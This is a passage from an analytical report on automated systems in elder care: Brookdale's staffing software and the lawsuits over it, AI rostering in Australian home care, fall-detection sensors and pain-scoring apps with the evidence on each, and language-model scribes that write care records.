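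Other states followed in 2025. Texas barred firms that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona passed a requirement, effective July 2026, that an insurer's medical director review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgement. The Texas wording is stricter because it could also cover a system that influences a doctor's formal decision.

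These state laws may do little for people like Lokken, because the federal override that defeated most of the plaintiffs' claims would probably also prevent states from enforcing such rules against Medicare Advantage plans. Members of those plans rely mainly on federal protections. In late 2024, CMS proposed specific safeguards for AI in Medicare Advantage, but it left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

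Most of these rules apply to the denial itself. They prohibit an insurer from letting software deny coverage by itself, which UnitedHealth says naviHealth has never done. They have much less effect on the earlier steps, where a prediction may help set the review date and a target may encourage a coordinator to refer the patient. CMS could check for this influence by comparing patients in similar condition who received short and long predictions. If those with short predictions lost coverage sooner, a doctor's signature on every denial would not show that the prediction had played no part.

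## Brookdale: software that sets staffing in assisted living

Brookdale Senior Living, the largest assisted-living company in the United States, uses software called Service Alignment to work out how many carers each of its buildings needs. Unlike the people in the Arkansas, Australia and UnitedHealth cases, Brookdale's residents get no letter stating how much care they will receive or when their cover will end. If the software underestimates the work, the whole building is short of carers, and which resident goes without help depends on what happens during the shift.

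Assisted-living homes provide a room, meals and help with tasks such as washing, dressing and taking medicine. The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024) reports that no federal law specifically regulates these homes and that only 13 states set minimum staffing levels. In most states, then, the operator decides how many carers are enough. The investigation drew on court records, internal documents and interviews with more than 35 current and former Brookdale employees.

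### From stopwatch to schedule

Service Alignment began about twenty years ago at Alterra Healthcare, which Brookdale later absorbed. Executives used stopwatches to time carers making beds, changing soiled briefs and doing other routine jobs. Brookdale introduced the system across its homes between 2013 and 2016. Staff assess each resident and list the tasks that person needs help with. The software multiplies each task by its standard time, adds up the minutes for all residents in the building and converts the total into a number of staff for each shift. The system follows fixed rules, and its results depend heavily on the standard times.

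Small errors in those times add up quickly. Take an invented home with 20 residents and an eight-hour evening shift:

| Task | Times per shift | Minutes allowed each time | Minutes needed each time | Minutes missing per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help in the toilet | 50 | 6 | 8 | 100 |
| Shower | 6 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Undressing and bed | 20 | 12 | 15 | 60 |
| Walk to dinner and back | 20 | 9 | 11 | 40 |
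| Evening medicines | 20 | 6 | 7 | 20 |

The software allows 960 minutes for a shift's work, which is exactly the time two carers have. The work takes 1,210 minutes, 250 more than that, although no single estimate is wrong by more than five minutes. The two carers have to rush or skip about a fifth of the work, even if they take no breaks and nobody falls ill.

The real complaints were similar. Residents at a home near Fort Worth often could not undress, shower and dress again in the 20 minutes allowed. Former managers said a shower could take two or three times as long for someone with dementia, who may refuse to undress in front of a carer they don't remember. In a Chicago building, the lifts were too small to take everyone to dinner in the few trips the software assumed.

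Even if the task times were accurate, adding them up would not show whether a carer is close enough to help. At a home in New Port Richey, Florida, the software calculated that the home needed fewer carers than it had buildings. Two carers may have time for all the tasks in three buildings, but at least one building will always be without staff.

When a resident regularly needed more time than the standard, Brookdale reassessed them and, where appropriate, charged more. The Post found that at one home in 2024, residents with special cognitive or psychological needs paid an extra $468 to $703 a month for an average of about 14 more minutes of care a day, or roughly $67 to $100 an hour. The arrangement also discouraged accurate reporting, because a carer who reported that a resident was slow in the shower might raise that resident's bill. A former manager in Connecticut said that many employees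 found this hard to do.

### Could managers overrule the numbers?

Brookdale's spokeswoman told the Post that Service Alignment is a "resource" for local managers, who set staffing as they see fit, and that the company adjusts the software for each building's layout and residents. Brookdale also told McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, that it disagreed with the Post's description of the tool.

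Former employees said managers had much less freedom. According to them, managers who scheduled more staff than the software advised had to propose a plan of correction, and those who did so repeatedly risked losing part of their annual bonus. Brookdale called this account inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. Greg Brown, who ran a Denver home spread over four buildings, said he resigned after three months because the software treated the home as a single building.

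Patricia McNeal, who managed a home in Jacksonville, Florida, said she repeatedly asked for more staff during the pandemic. When none came, she scheduled extra workers as "training" staff without approval, and Brookdale fired her. The company disputes her account, but documents show that it cited poor stewardship of its resources as a reason for firing her.

An internal email is stronger evidence than these recollections. In it, Kelly Rubin, a senior director in charge of the system, warned regional managers that the software would probably show that some homes needed more staff, but said no home would get more than two additional full-time employees, whatever the result. Rubin told the Post that she expected increases because the roughly 500 newly acquired homes moving to the system were staffed less generously than Brookdale's existing homes, and that she meant to help managers judge what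 residents needed. Even so, the email shows that head office had decided in advance how far to follow the formula if it showed a need for more carers.

Managers' complaints sometimes succeeded. Brookdale sent someone to the Chicago building to time the journeys, then restored the earlier staffing level. The company could evidently check its standard times against a real building, so any failure to do so elsewhere after similar complaints is harder to excuse.

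### Louise Walker's death

A few weeks after Brookdale fired McNeal, a carer at the Jacksonville home found Louise Walker, an 89-year-old with dementia and a high risk of falling, bleeding on the floor of her room. She died of a brain haemorrhage four days later.

Police found that Walker had been alone for two hours and 40 minutes, although the home's policy was to check residents at least every two hours. State investigators cited Brookdale for neglect because staff had not supervised her properly and had responded too slowly. The hospital was two minutes' drive away, but she did not reach its emergency department until nearly two hours after the carer found her.

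Service Alignment is only alleged to have contributed to Walker's death. Two employees were looking after more than a dozen people in the dementia unit that night, but the medication technician had gone home early, with permission. The remaining carer, Marie Berleus, was on her fourth 12-hour night shift of the week and spoke limited English. She texted her boss and searched for paperwork before calling a non-emergency ambulance 40 minutes after finding Walker. Brookdale denies causing the death, and its lawyers noted that the family's medical expert could not say that a faster response would necessarily have saved her.

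Berleus could easily have become a moral crumple zone, since she delayed calling for help. But Walker's daughter, who sued Brookdale, told the Post, "I don't blame a lot of the people who work there."

The Post also described a man who froze to death in the courtyard of a Brookdale home in Destin, Florida, on Christmas Day 2020, after more than 12 hours unattended. A carer told police that she had warned executives about the number of staff. The Post said it was unclear whether the software had contributed, so the case is evidence of poor supervision but reveals little about the formula.

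### Why staffing evidence rarely explains one injury

Staffing probably affects residents' health. A study that the federal Medicare agency sent to Congress in 2001 found that long-stay nursing-home residents were more likely to have problems such as pressure sores and weight loss when nursing time fell below about 4.1 hours per resident per day. The current US average is slightly below that.

This kind of evidence is limited because homes with more staff may also have better managers, and homes with sicker residents may need more staff, which can hide the benefit of higher staffing. Assisted-living homes also have different residents and fewer nurses than nursing homes, so the 4.1-hour figure does not apply to Brookdale.

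Applying the average to one person is a bigger problem. Suppose that 10 of every 100 residents fall in a month with enough carers and 14 fall in a month with too few. Short staffing accounts for four of the 14 falls, but no one can tell which four. For any one resident who fell in the short-staffed month, the chance that enough carers would have prevented the fall is about 29%, and a person suing for an injury usually has to show that the alleged cause was more likely than not responsible. Across 100 homes with 100 residents each, the same shortage would cause about 400 extra falls a month. An operator could therefore be almost certain that its schedules were injuring residents, even though no resident could prove that short staffing caused their own fall.

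Details of a particular case can improve those odds. Walker's missed check is much more useful evidence than an average. But a carer who arrived on time would have found her at most 40 minutes sooner, and she might still have fallen.

### What the lawsuits achieved

Stacia Stiner and other residents and relatives filed a class action against Brookdale in California in July 2017. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stiner v Brookdale Order re Class Certification* (2023), they alleged that the company staffed its homes using corporate procedures that were not reasonably designed to deliver the help residents needed, and that this broke disability law. They also alleged that Brookdale misled customers, who would expect a company that assessed their needs to hire enough people to meet them.

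Brookdale tried to avoid the case by arguing that other entities owned and ran the homes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument because Brookdale had admitted operating the homes in its court filings and many of the entities appeared to be its subsidiaries or predecessors. But in March 2023 Judge Haywood Gilliam refused to let the staffing claims proceed as a class action. *Class Action Staffing Claims Against Senior Living Communities* (Gordon and Vu, 2023), a briefing for the industry, quotes his concern that such claims require "granular and individualized inquiries about injury and causation". The Post adds that the plaintiffs had not shown that Brookdale's homes were "similarly staffed".

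A similar case against a rival, Sunrise Senior Living, got further. In *Heredia v. Sunrise*, another California federal court certified a class in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the decision in August 2023. Residents had signed standard contracts promising that Sunrise would use its assessments to identify the care they needed, and there was evidence that local staff had little discretion to change carers' hours.

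The contrast gives operators a reason to say that managers are free to depart from the software. If they are, the homes differ and residents will struggle to sue together. Even if managers have little real freedom, the company still benefits in court from saying they do, while a manager who departs from the software may lose a bonus or a job.

Gordon and Vu thought the *Heredia* appeal had effectively overruled the decision in *Stiner*, but the class claims Brookdale eventually settled concerned accessibility and transport, not staffing, according to RBGG's *Stiner v. Brookdale*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm. Gilliam approved the settlement on 24 October 2025, calling it "fair, adequate, and reasonable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Gives Final Blessing to End Brookdale's Accessibility Suit* (2025). Brookdale agreed to renovate three homes. The only staffing terms RBGG lists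 are clearer language for residents and two years of reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers, both limited to two homes. Four plaintiffs had died during the eight years of litigation, according to a news report reposted by NASGA (2025), a campaign group. The case ended without a ruling on whether Service Alignment's times were too short.

Timesheets may be better evidence, because they show who was at work. In litigation over seven Brookdale homes in North Carolina, an expert for the plaintiffs found that every home fell below the state's minimum for care staff on at least 10% of shifts between 2016 and 2022, and four fell below it on at least a third. Brookdale's expert replied that the analysis missed employees such as cooks, who clock in under another department but help with care when they have time.

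Other settlements have changed what companies promise. Emeritus, which Brookdale acquired in 2014, faced claims that it advertised staffing based on residents' evaluations but staffed its homes to a labour budget. The case ended in a $13 million settlement, according to Truth in Advertising's *Emeritus and Brookdale Senior Living*. Gordon and Vu describe a court order requiring another operator to tell new residents that it does not guarantee anyone a specific number of minutes of care. This disclosure makes the contract more honest but does not increase staffing.

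A second order they describe does require the operator to provide staff for all the minutes its assessment software calculates, plus 20% for charting, talking to families and similar work. In the invented home above, this would raise the schedule from 960 to 1,152 minutes, still 58 fewer than the hands-on tasks take. The order relies on the operator's task times, so a company with unrealistic times could comply in full and still have too few carers.

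### Nobody decided that this resident should wait

Tammy Dobbs knew that Arkansas had cut her hours, and she could appeal. A Brookdale resident who misses a shower cannot tell whether the software's estimate of care time was wrong, an aide was off sick or staff were handling an emergency. The resident has no decision to appeal, and often there is no record of the missed care.

When two residents call at once, the carer must decide whom to help first, and is the only person who makes a choice about a named resident. That choice is visible and easy to criticise. Someone who had never met either resident decided years earlier to allow 20 minutes for a shower. This is the problem of many hands, but the people involved did not all have the same information. A manager sees one building, while Brookdale's head office had the standard times, timesheets and managers' complaints from hundreds of buildings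 and could have compared them. Head office therefore has the most to explain, even where nobody can prove that the formula caused a particular fall. In a related legal claim, corporate negligence, a plaintiff argues that a company's own failings caused an injury.

A Senate committee questioned Brookdale, Sunrise and Atria, another large chain, about the cost and quality of their care. By the time the Post's article appeared, the committee had declined to publish their answers.

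### Automated rosters in 2026

Newer software also chooses which worker goes where, and when. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) found that employers often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. The report was published in November for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional hospital nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week failing to find anyone able to override the scheduling system. This composite story shows what nurses worry about but not how common the problem is, and hospitals have more staff on hand than most care homes.

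Australian home care offers more direct evidence. Uniting, a large care provider, introduced an AI rostering tool called Biarri in 2026. The Health Services Union's *Biari rostering system update at Home & Community Care ACT* (2026) says managers told staff in April that they expected problems while they improved the data behind the tool. By the end of June, union members were reporting longer journeys, more broken shifts, less continuity for clients and visits scheduled too tightly to allow a meal break. The union's *Issues persist with the Biarri Rostering System* (2026) says Uniting acknowledged "challenges" and was working on them. Uniting therefore knew before the launch that its data were poor, and clients and workers had to deal with the resulting problems while it improved them.

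Another union, the United Workers Union, took similar complaints to a parliamentary committee. In a survey of its members, 20% said AI had made their hours more unpredictable, and 15% said they had received less work or been denied shifts, according to *Failed AI rosters in aged care* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, The Guardian. One client told a worker that she was the 52nd carer to visit. None of these accounts measures harm to clients, and all come from unions with an interest in the dispute, though Uniting's admission supports part of them.

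The favourable evidence has a similar gap. Tarre (2026) reports in *AI scheduling tool cuts aged care rostering delays* that a supplier's trial at the provider ECH halved the time schedulers spent on morning changes and freed 15 hours a week. Those figures don't show whether clients saw familiar carers or got their showers on time.

Scheduling software at RSL LifeCare, another provider, has some of the same faults as Service Alignment. HSU's *Incorrect travel time between clients at LifeCare @ Home* reports that schedulers there confirmed the software's automatic travel times are not always accurate. If each of seven journeys takes five minutes longer than the software allows, the last client of the day waits an extra 35 minutes or gets a shorter visit.

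Uniting's staff can ask for an exemption from the automated roster for a client who needs special consideration. This safeguard depends on a worker who knows the client well enough to ask. Teresa Hetherington, a home care worker in New South Wales, said automated rosters now send her to people she has never met and may not see again, which makes it much harder to notice that someone is getting worse.

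## Fall alarms and pain scores: systems that watch residents

At night, a care home may have nobody in the corridor to see a resident get up, so many homes use sensors that raise an alarm when a resident leaves her bed, falls or calls out. Other software scores pain in people who can no longer describe it. These systems alert a worker that something may be wrong, but they do not set anyone's hours or end anyone's cover. A resident benefits only if the worker acts on the alert.

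### From a movement to a carer's phone

Homes use four main kinds of sensor, sometimes in combination.

| Sensor | What it picks up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The position of people in the room | Anything out of view, including bathrooms without a camera |
| Radar | Reflected radio waves, which show where a body is and how it moves | Rooms without a sensor |
| Acoustic | Sounds such as choking, coughing or a call for help, often together with motion | Someone who falls and lies quietly |
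| Bed sensor or floor mat | Pressure or movement in bed, or a step onto the mat | What happens after the person has left the bed |

*Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* (Bayen, Nickels and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system from the American company SafelyYou. A wall camera films the bedroom, and software trained to recognise people checks whether any part of a body other than the feet is touching the floor. If so, the home gets a phone call, and staff can watch the recording to see how the person landed. The system detects anyone on the floor, however they got there, so a carer who kneels to tie a resident's shoe could set it off.

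Radar sensors detect movement without showing staff a picture. In *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium*, Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues (2026) tested a ceiling sensor that looks like a smoke detector. A neural network uses its readings to distinguish attempts to leave the bed from ordinary turning over, and the alert sounds on nurses' smartphones. BCP Council (2026) tried acoustic systems in care homes in Dorset. These detect changes in sound during the night and send alerts to a handheld device. According to *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, some bed sensors also report vital signs, so staff can make a "virtual bed check" without opening the door.

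People do not always agree on what counts as a fall either. In *The Validity of Video Fall Detection for Assisted Living Residents with Dementia* (Jones, Davis and colleagues, 2025), trained researchers watched 100 clips of residents on the ground and recognised 41 of the 50 that showed falls. They had most trouble with people who slid slowly from the bed to the floor.

A bed-exit warning may prevent a fall if somebody arrives in time. A fall alarm goes off after the resident has fallen, so its direct benefit is that they spend less time on the floor.

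### Do monitored residents fall less often?

The best controlled evidence from care homes comes from a trial in three French nursing homes, *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls* (Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 213 residents, with an average age of nearly 88, to have a camera system in their bedroom or not. The system messaged staff when it detected a fall between 8 pm and 7 am. Over a year, residents with cameras averaged 0.24 serious falls each, and those without averaged 0.49. About 20% of the camera group had at least one serious fall, compared with 33% of the control group. The researchers report no funding and no conflicts of interest.

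A camera that reacts to a fall cannot prevent that fall. The researchers suggest that the system revealed minor falls, so staff could plan how to prevent worse ones. One reason to doubt this is that the camera group had 45% fewer falls per person than the control group in the mornings and afternoons, when the cameras were off, but only 20% fewer at night, when they were on. A good prevention plan could protect people at all hours, though, and the cameras may have caught night falls that nobody noticed in rooms without cameras. The same pattern would also appear if the groups differed for some reason unrelated to the cameras.

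The study has two further problems. Staff knew who had a camera, and the researchers suspect that staff who disliked the system recorded falls more diligently in the control group. Also, 31 residents in the camera group and 18 in the control group died or left early, but the published rates divide the falls by the number of residents who started. If every resident who had a serious fall stayed to the end, then 29% of those who stayed in the camera group had one, compared with 40% in the control group, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

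*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of fall detection systems in hospitals and long-term care. The systems did not consistently reduce falls or injuries, though users mostly liked them. Five of the studies were randomised trials, and only one of those, with 44 participants, took place in long-term care.

Hospital trials are much larger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of clinical trials* (Cortés, Pineros and colleagues, 2021) combined four studies with 29,789 patients and found that 3.0% of those with sensors fell, compared with 2.4% of those without. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) had 18 Australian wards cut back their bed and chair alarms. Wards that reduced their use narrowly met the margin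 the hospitals had set in advance for doing no worse on falls. The effect on falls was uncertain in wards that tried to stop using alarms altogether, but their patients slept better.

Radar may improve on the older devices. On the Swiss hospital ward that Eichenbrenner and colleagues studied, patients with delirium had 11.5 bed-exit falls per 1,000 patient days with radar and 22.6 with a floor mat. But the result is based on only 29 falls, patients went to whichever room was free instead of being randomised, and the ward's staff had helped to develop the radar. The study also had no group without an alarm. It was funded by a foundation, Velux Stiftung.

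The evidence is more encouraging on how long people lie on the floor. Sawadogo and colleagues cite an estimate that lying there for more than an hour raises the death rate over the next six months by 50%, although frailer people probably lie there longer anyway. In the six Californian dementia-care homes that Bayen and colleagues studied, the average time on the floor fell from 43 minutes to 14. Eight of 26 fallers lay there for more than an hour before staff received live alerts, and none of 141 did afterwards. However, about two-thirds of the drop in the average came before the alarm was in use. It had already fallen to 23 minutes in the months when staff only watched recordings once a week, which may be because they changed their rounds or knew the cameras would time them. The study had no control group, and some of the researchers worked for SafelyYou.

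The reported effects in English pilots are large. Lancaster University's *Independent Evaluation of the Nobi lamp pilot in Lancashire and South Cumbria* examines Nobi, a ceiling lamp with a built-in AI fall detector. Falls dropped by about 32% in an evaluation of almost 80 homes, according to Health Tech Digital's *Care homes cut falls and response times following large‑scale AI smart lighting*. Hospital transfers fell by 79% in the six Dorset homes with acoustic monitoring, according to Bournemouth One's *Bournemouth care homes see falls drop*. The supplier Ally Cares advertises an 87% reduction in night-time falls in North London homes.

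These percentages alone do not show how much the devices achieved. A home is most likely to buy alarms after a bad run of falls, when the number of falls would tend to drop anyway. Staff also get training and attention during a pilot, which may itself reduce falls. *PD210 Sustainable Innovation In UK Care Homes* (Nguyen, Wark and colleagues, 2025) studied acoustic monitoring in four English homes and concluded that it may reduce the risk of falls by showing staff who is up and about, but cannot itself predict or prevent them.

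Much of the research on fall technology for people with dementia has not tested it on them. Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, found 13 studies, six of which tested the technology only on healthy volunteers. A young volunteer who drops onto a mat in a laboratory moves very differently from an older resident who slides down the side of a bed. Radar, acoustic and bed sensors also still lack large randomised trials in care homes that measure injuries and hospital visits.

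### Four things that have to go right

An alarm helps a resident who has fallen only if the system detects the fall, the alert reaches a carer, the carer is free to come promptly and they do the right thing, such as checking for a head injury before lifting her. Suppose the chances of these, each assuming the step before has succeeded, are 95%, 98%, 80% and 90%. The chance that all four happen is

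0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.67.

The supplier could truthfully advertise that its detector catches 95% of falls even if a third of fallers do not get prompt and proper help. These figures are invented, but some fallers in California also went without prompt help. Once live alerts began there, 77% of fallers had a carer with them within ten minutes.

| Change | Fall detected | Alert delivered | Carer free | Right action | All four |
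|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 98% | 80% | 90% | 67% |
| Better detector | 99% | 98% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| More carers at night | 95% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| More sensitive detector with more false alarms | 99% | 98% | 65% | 90% | 57% |

In this example, extra staff help far more than a better detector does. The last row shows that care can get worse when the developer makes the detector more sensitive. The detector catches more falls, but it also sends carers to more rooms where nothing has happened, so they are less often free for the next real fall.

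How long a resident waits after a missed alert depends on how often the home makes routine checks. With checks every two hours and no sensor, a resident who falls waits about an hour on average. With the sensor at the starting point in the table, a carer comes promptly in about 74% of cases (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80). If a prompt response takes ten minutes and everyone else waits for the next check, the average wait drops to about 23 minutes. But if the home relies on the sensor and checks only every eight hours, the average wait is about 69 minutes, longer than with two-hourly checks and no sensor. A busy carer would often come before the next check, which would shorten these waits. Even so, a home can lose much of the benefit of an alarm by cutting its rounds, and two-thirds of the homes in the Dorset pilot reduced their scheduled night checks.

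### Why most alarms are false

Falls are rare compared with everything else that happens in a bedroom. Consider a home with 60 residents who each fall 1.5 times a year, about the rate in the French control group. That makes 90 falls a year, of which a detector with 90% sensitivity would catch 81. Suppose each room also produces one false alarm every ten days, or 2,190 a year across the home. The share of alarms that are real is

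81 ÷ (81 + 2,190) ≈ 3.6%.

A carer would answer about 27 false alarms for every real one. Half of the alarms would be real only if each room produced just one false alarm about every nine months.

A carer who has answered 27 false alarms may reasonably finish helping another resident before answering the next one. Nurses use the term alarm fatigue for the loss of attention that follows repeated false alarms. It's the opposite of automation bias, because staff come to trust the system too little. If the next alarm turns out to be real, blaming the carer ignores the false alarms that gave them reason to doubt it.

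Bed-exit warnings are harder to classify as true or false. The Swiss ward recorded 19,437 warnings and 29 falls during bed-exit monitoring, or about 670 warnings per fall. Many of the warnings were probably correct because someone was getting up, and a nurse who responded may have prevented a fall.

The number of false alarms also depends on choices the developer makes. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Post-Fall Lying Posture Using a Low-Resolution Infrared Sensor* reports roughly 100 false alerts per hour of activity other than lying down, in tests on ten healthy adults. The software waited only a fifth of a second before confirming that someone was lying down. A longer wait would remove many of the false alerts but slightly delay the real ones. The developer can test this trade-off before selling the product, and the home can ask for the results.

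### South Australia's cameras and the fall nobody answered

From March 2021 to March 2022, SA Health, South Australia's health department, tried an AI camera system at two of its residential sites. Australian Seniors News named Sturdie Trade Services as the technology partner. Crikey (2022) reported that the software monitored for falls, screams, calls for help and people needing assistance, and that an off-site centre then telephoned staff.

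The department and the sites expected about ten false alerts a day. They got three times as many, more than 12,000 over the year, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. Staff set off many of them by crouching to help a resident move. In the final months staff could no longer answer every alert, and at least one they left unanswered was for a real fall.

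The consultancy PwC, which evaluated the trial, found that people had worried from the outset that the programmed events did not match how residents normally moved. Someone therefore knew of the problem early enough to test the system in a few rooms first. PwC did not assess the technology's capability, so its review does not show how much of the failure was due to the supplier's software and how much to the department's preparation. The health minister, Chris Picton, called the trial a "botched rollout". In *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022), a written answer published by the Parliament of South Australia, the government acknowledged the unanswered fall and a cost of $839,564 but named no person or company as responsible.

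In Louise Walker's case, by contrast, the investigators who cited Brookdale for neglect could point to a specific missed check. An alarm system can provide the same kind of evidence if it records when each alert arrived and who answered it. Because the record can also be used to blame a carer, it should show what else was happening at the time, including how many other alerts were waiting.

### Judging the whole path from signal to care

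Min and Min (2026) argue in *AI in Long-Term Care* that a model's accuracy is only part of its reliability, which also depends on whether the home consistently turns information about a resident into suitable and timely care, and whether people can find and correct failures along the way. They divide this into five functions, each of which went wrong to some degree in South Australia.

| Function | What it involves | What happened in South Australia |
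|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Capturing information about the resident and the room | The system was too sensitive to ordinary noise |
| Inference | Turning that information into an alert or prediction | The software mistook crouching staff for falling residents |
| Verification and contextualisation | Judging what the alert means for this resident | Staff had to work out which of about 33 alerts a day were real |
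| Response and escalation | Acting in time, and calling for more help if needed | At least one resident who fell got no response to the alert |
| Learning and adaptation | Using mistakes to change the system or the work | Accuracy improved, but never enough for staff and managers |

Min and Min call their framework "closed-loop" because of the last function, which the multiplication above leaves out. A home that reviews every missed fall can raise each of the four chances over time instead of repeating the same failures.

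Min and Min evaluate a system by asking where the path is failing, who has the authority to check an alert and act on it, whether staff can keep up the required response, and whether managers learn of failures and correct them. They want homes to name in advance the person who checks alerts, and to give that person enough time and the power to override. They treat persistent staff overload first as a fault in design and management. On that view, the carer who missed the real fall in South Australia should not be the first person blamed.

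No one has tested whether the framework prevents harm. It began with one author's professional experience in a single country, and its literature search was selective. It leaves legal liability to each country's law. It also excludes rostering software, which is a little awkward because a system like Brookdale's Service Alignment can determine whether any carer is free to answer an alarm. A home that examines its alarms but not its rosters may therefore miss the main cause of a slow response.

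### PainChek: a score from a camera and a carer

PainChek is an app for assessing pain in people who cannot reliably describe it, including many with advanced dementia. Researchers at Curtin University in Western Australia developed it. A carer points a phone or tablet at the resident's face for a few seconds, and the software looks for nine facial movements associated with pain, such as a lowered brow or a wrinkled nose. The carer then answers yes or no to 33 questions about the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. They record, for example, whether the resident is moaning, guarding part of the body, resisting care or sleeping badly. Each sign adds one point:

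total (0–42) = facial movements found by the software (0–9) + signs recorded by the carer (0–33).

A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 or more severe pain.

The carer therefore controls most of the score. Even if the software finds all nine facial movements, the total cannot rise above "mild" unless the carer also records other signs. Suppose the app works as designed and finds five movements in a man with an untreated hip fracture. A carer who knows him records eight other signs, bringing his total to 13, or moderate pain. An agency worker who has never met him does not know that he usually walks to breakfast and sleeps through the night, so she records only three, bringing his total to 8, or mild pain.

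In 2017, Mustafa Atee and colleagues, who developed the app, compared it with the Abbey Pain Scale, an established checklist for people who cannot speak for themselves. They made 353 paired assessments of 40 care-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly.

This is good evidence that the app agrees with an existing method, but the Abbey scale also relies on an observer's judgement. If observers tend to mistake fear for pain, or miss pain in very quiet people, both tools could make the same error, and nobody could check by asking the resident. Comparing scores also cannot show whether residents receive better pain relief, which would require a trial that follows their treatment.

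PainChek has been on the market as a medical device in Australia and Europe since 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in October 2025. Such approval covers the product and its intended use, but does not guarantee that a carer has answered the 33 questions accurately.

The division of responsibility for the pain score is fairly clear. The company chose the facial movements, the questions and the cut-offs, and should know how well the software reads faces stiffened by a stroke or Parkinson's disease. The carer is responsible for looking properly and recording what they see, and the home for giving them the time and training to do so. The nurse must decide what the score means for the resident. A score of 5 is no reason to ignore a woman who cries out whenever someone moves her leg, and a score of 16 does not show whether she needs a painkiller, an X-ray or a different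 mattress. Unlike an Australian assessor with a funding level, the nurse can act on their own examination of the resident, whatever the score.

### Consent when a resident cannot decide

Many of the residents who might benefit most from monitoring cannot give informed consent to it. In the Californian homes, a legal representative, usually a close relative, had to agree on the resident's behalf. Staff also explained the cameras to the residents, who could refuse one by showing any sign of objection, spoken or not. Requiring both is sensible, because a person who cannot weigh a privacy policy may still know that she does not want to be filmed. Only 66 of the 193 residents took part. Those who did not, or their representatives, cited privacy or felt that the resident was not yet at risk of falling.

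There is a serious case for monitoring. Bayen and colleagues cite a study of people over 90 in which 94% of those in institutions who had a call alarm and could not get up after a fall did not use it. A call button is little help to someone who has forgotten what it is for. Routine checks also intrude on privacy, since a carer opens the door and may wake the resident several times a night. Half the homes in the Dorset pilot reported that residents slept better. Cameras can also reveal abuse, and National Seniors Australia's *Aged care CCTV trial ‘failures’ reported* notes that families had exposed abuse in care with hidden cameras. In the South Australian trial, most residents were untroubled by the false alerts, and some found the extra attention comforting.

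A camera in a resident's bedroom can also record her undressing, receiving intimate care and seeing her family. South Australian staff worried more about residents' dignity than about being watched at work, according to *12,000 false alerts in failed CCTV aged care trial*, from the state's nursing union, ANMF (SA Branch). Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia Oct 2022* (2022) argued that there was still too little evidence that surveillance alone reduces accidental injuries. It cited a study of psychiatric units in which cameras made residents and staff feel more secure without making them safer. A family may agree to a camera because it reassures them, even though the resident is the one who loses privacy.

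Design can reduce that loss. The French system showed staff only a still image and switched off when they entered the room and registered their presence. A committee had to approve access to any recorded sequence, and people in shared rooms could not take part if a roommate objected. Radar captures no images, but it still reveals when and how often a person gets up. Eichenbrenner and colleagues write that France forbids camera-based bed-exit systems of the kind a Swiss university hospital introduced. Yet the camera system from the French nursing-home trial is sold throughout France, so the ban may be narrower than their description suggests.

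Agreeing to a sensor is also different from agreeing to fewer checks by staff. A daughter may accept a camera because she thinks it adds to her mother's care, while the home plans to replace the two-hourly check with it. Before she decides, the home should tell her which checks will stop, who will answer an alarm at night, and what will happen if that person is busy with someone else.

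## Language models that write and summarise care records

Care workers record their observations and actions so that the next shift, a visiting doctor or an official reviewing someone's hours can rely on the record. Language models now produce part of it. A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text which words are likely to follow others. Care organisations use transcription tools, or AI scribes, to turn recorded conversations into notes, and summarisers to condense existing notes. Employers normally expect a worker to read and approve the result.

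The Arkansas formula, the Australian algorithm and nH Predict all start from what somebody recorded about a person, so a false line in a note can lead to a wrong decision even if every later step works as designed.

### From a conversation to a signed note

*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a typical process at China Medical University Hospital in Taiwan. A nurse dictates into a mobile device, and speech-recognition software transcribes the speech. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, arranges the text into a standard nursing note, and the nurse reviews the note before sending it to the hospital's records. Some care tools record the whole conversation with the resident instead of a nurse's dictation, so they must also identify who said what.

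Errors can enter at every step:

1. The microphone picks up only sound. If a resident winces as she stands up and nobody mentions it, the note won't either. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, raises this worry about the tools that UK public bodies are adopting.
2. The speech recogniser can mishear. "She's not sleeping" and "she's now sleeping" differ by one letter, and many residents speak softly or have slurred speech after a stroke.
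3. The software that separates speakers can credit a remark to the wrong person.
4. The language model decides what to keep. It may drop a detail that matters, or state a guess as a fact. A man who skipped lunch because his son was bringing cake may appear in the record as having a poor appetite.
5. The worker can file the note under the wrong resident or approve it without reading it properly.

A language model can invent something that nobody said. Developers call this a hallucination. It happens because the model writes what is likely to come next, and a likely sentence may be untrue. "No complaints of pain" is a common line in care notes, so a model may write it after a visit in which nobody asked about pain.

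A summariser works from written notes, so it can't misinterpret a recording, but it inherits any mistakes in those notes. It also has to leave out most of the material to produce a summary.

### Trials in Austrian nursing homes

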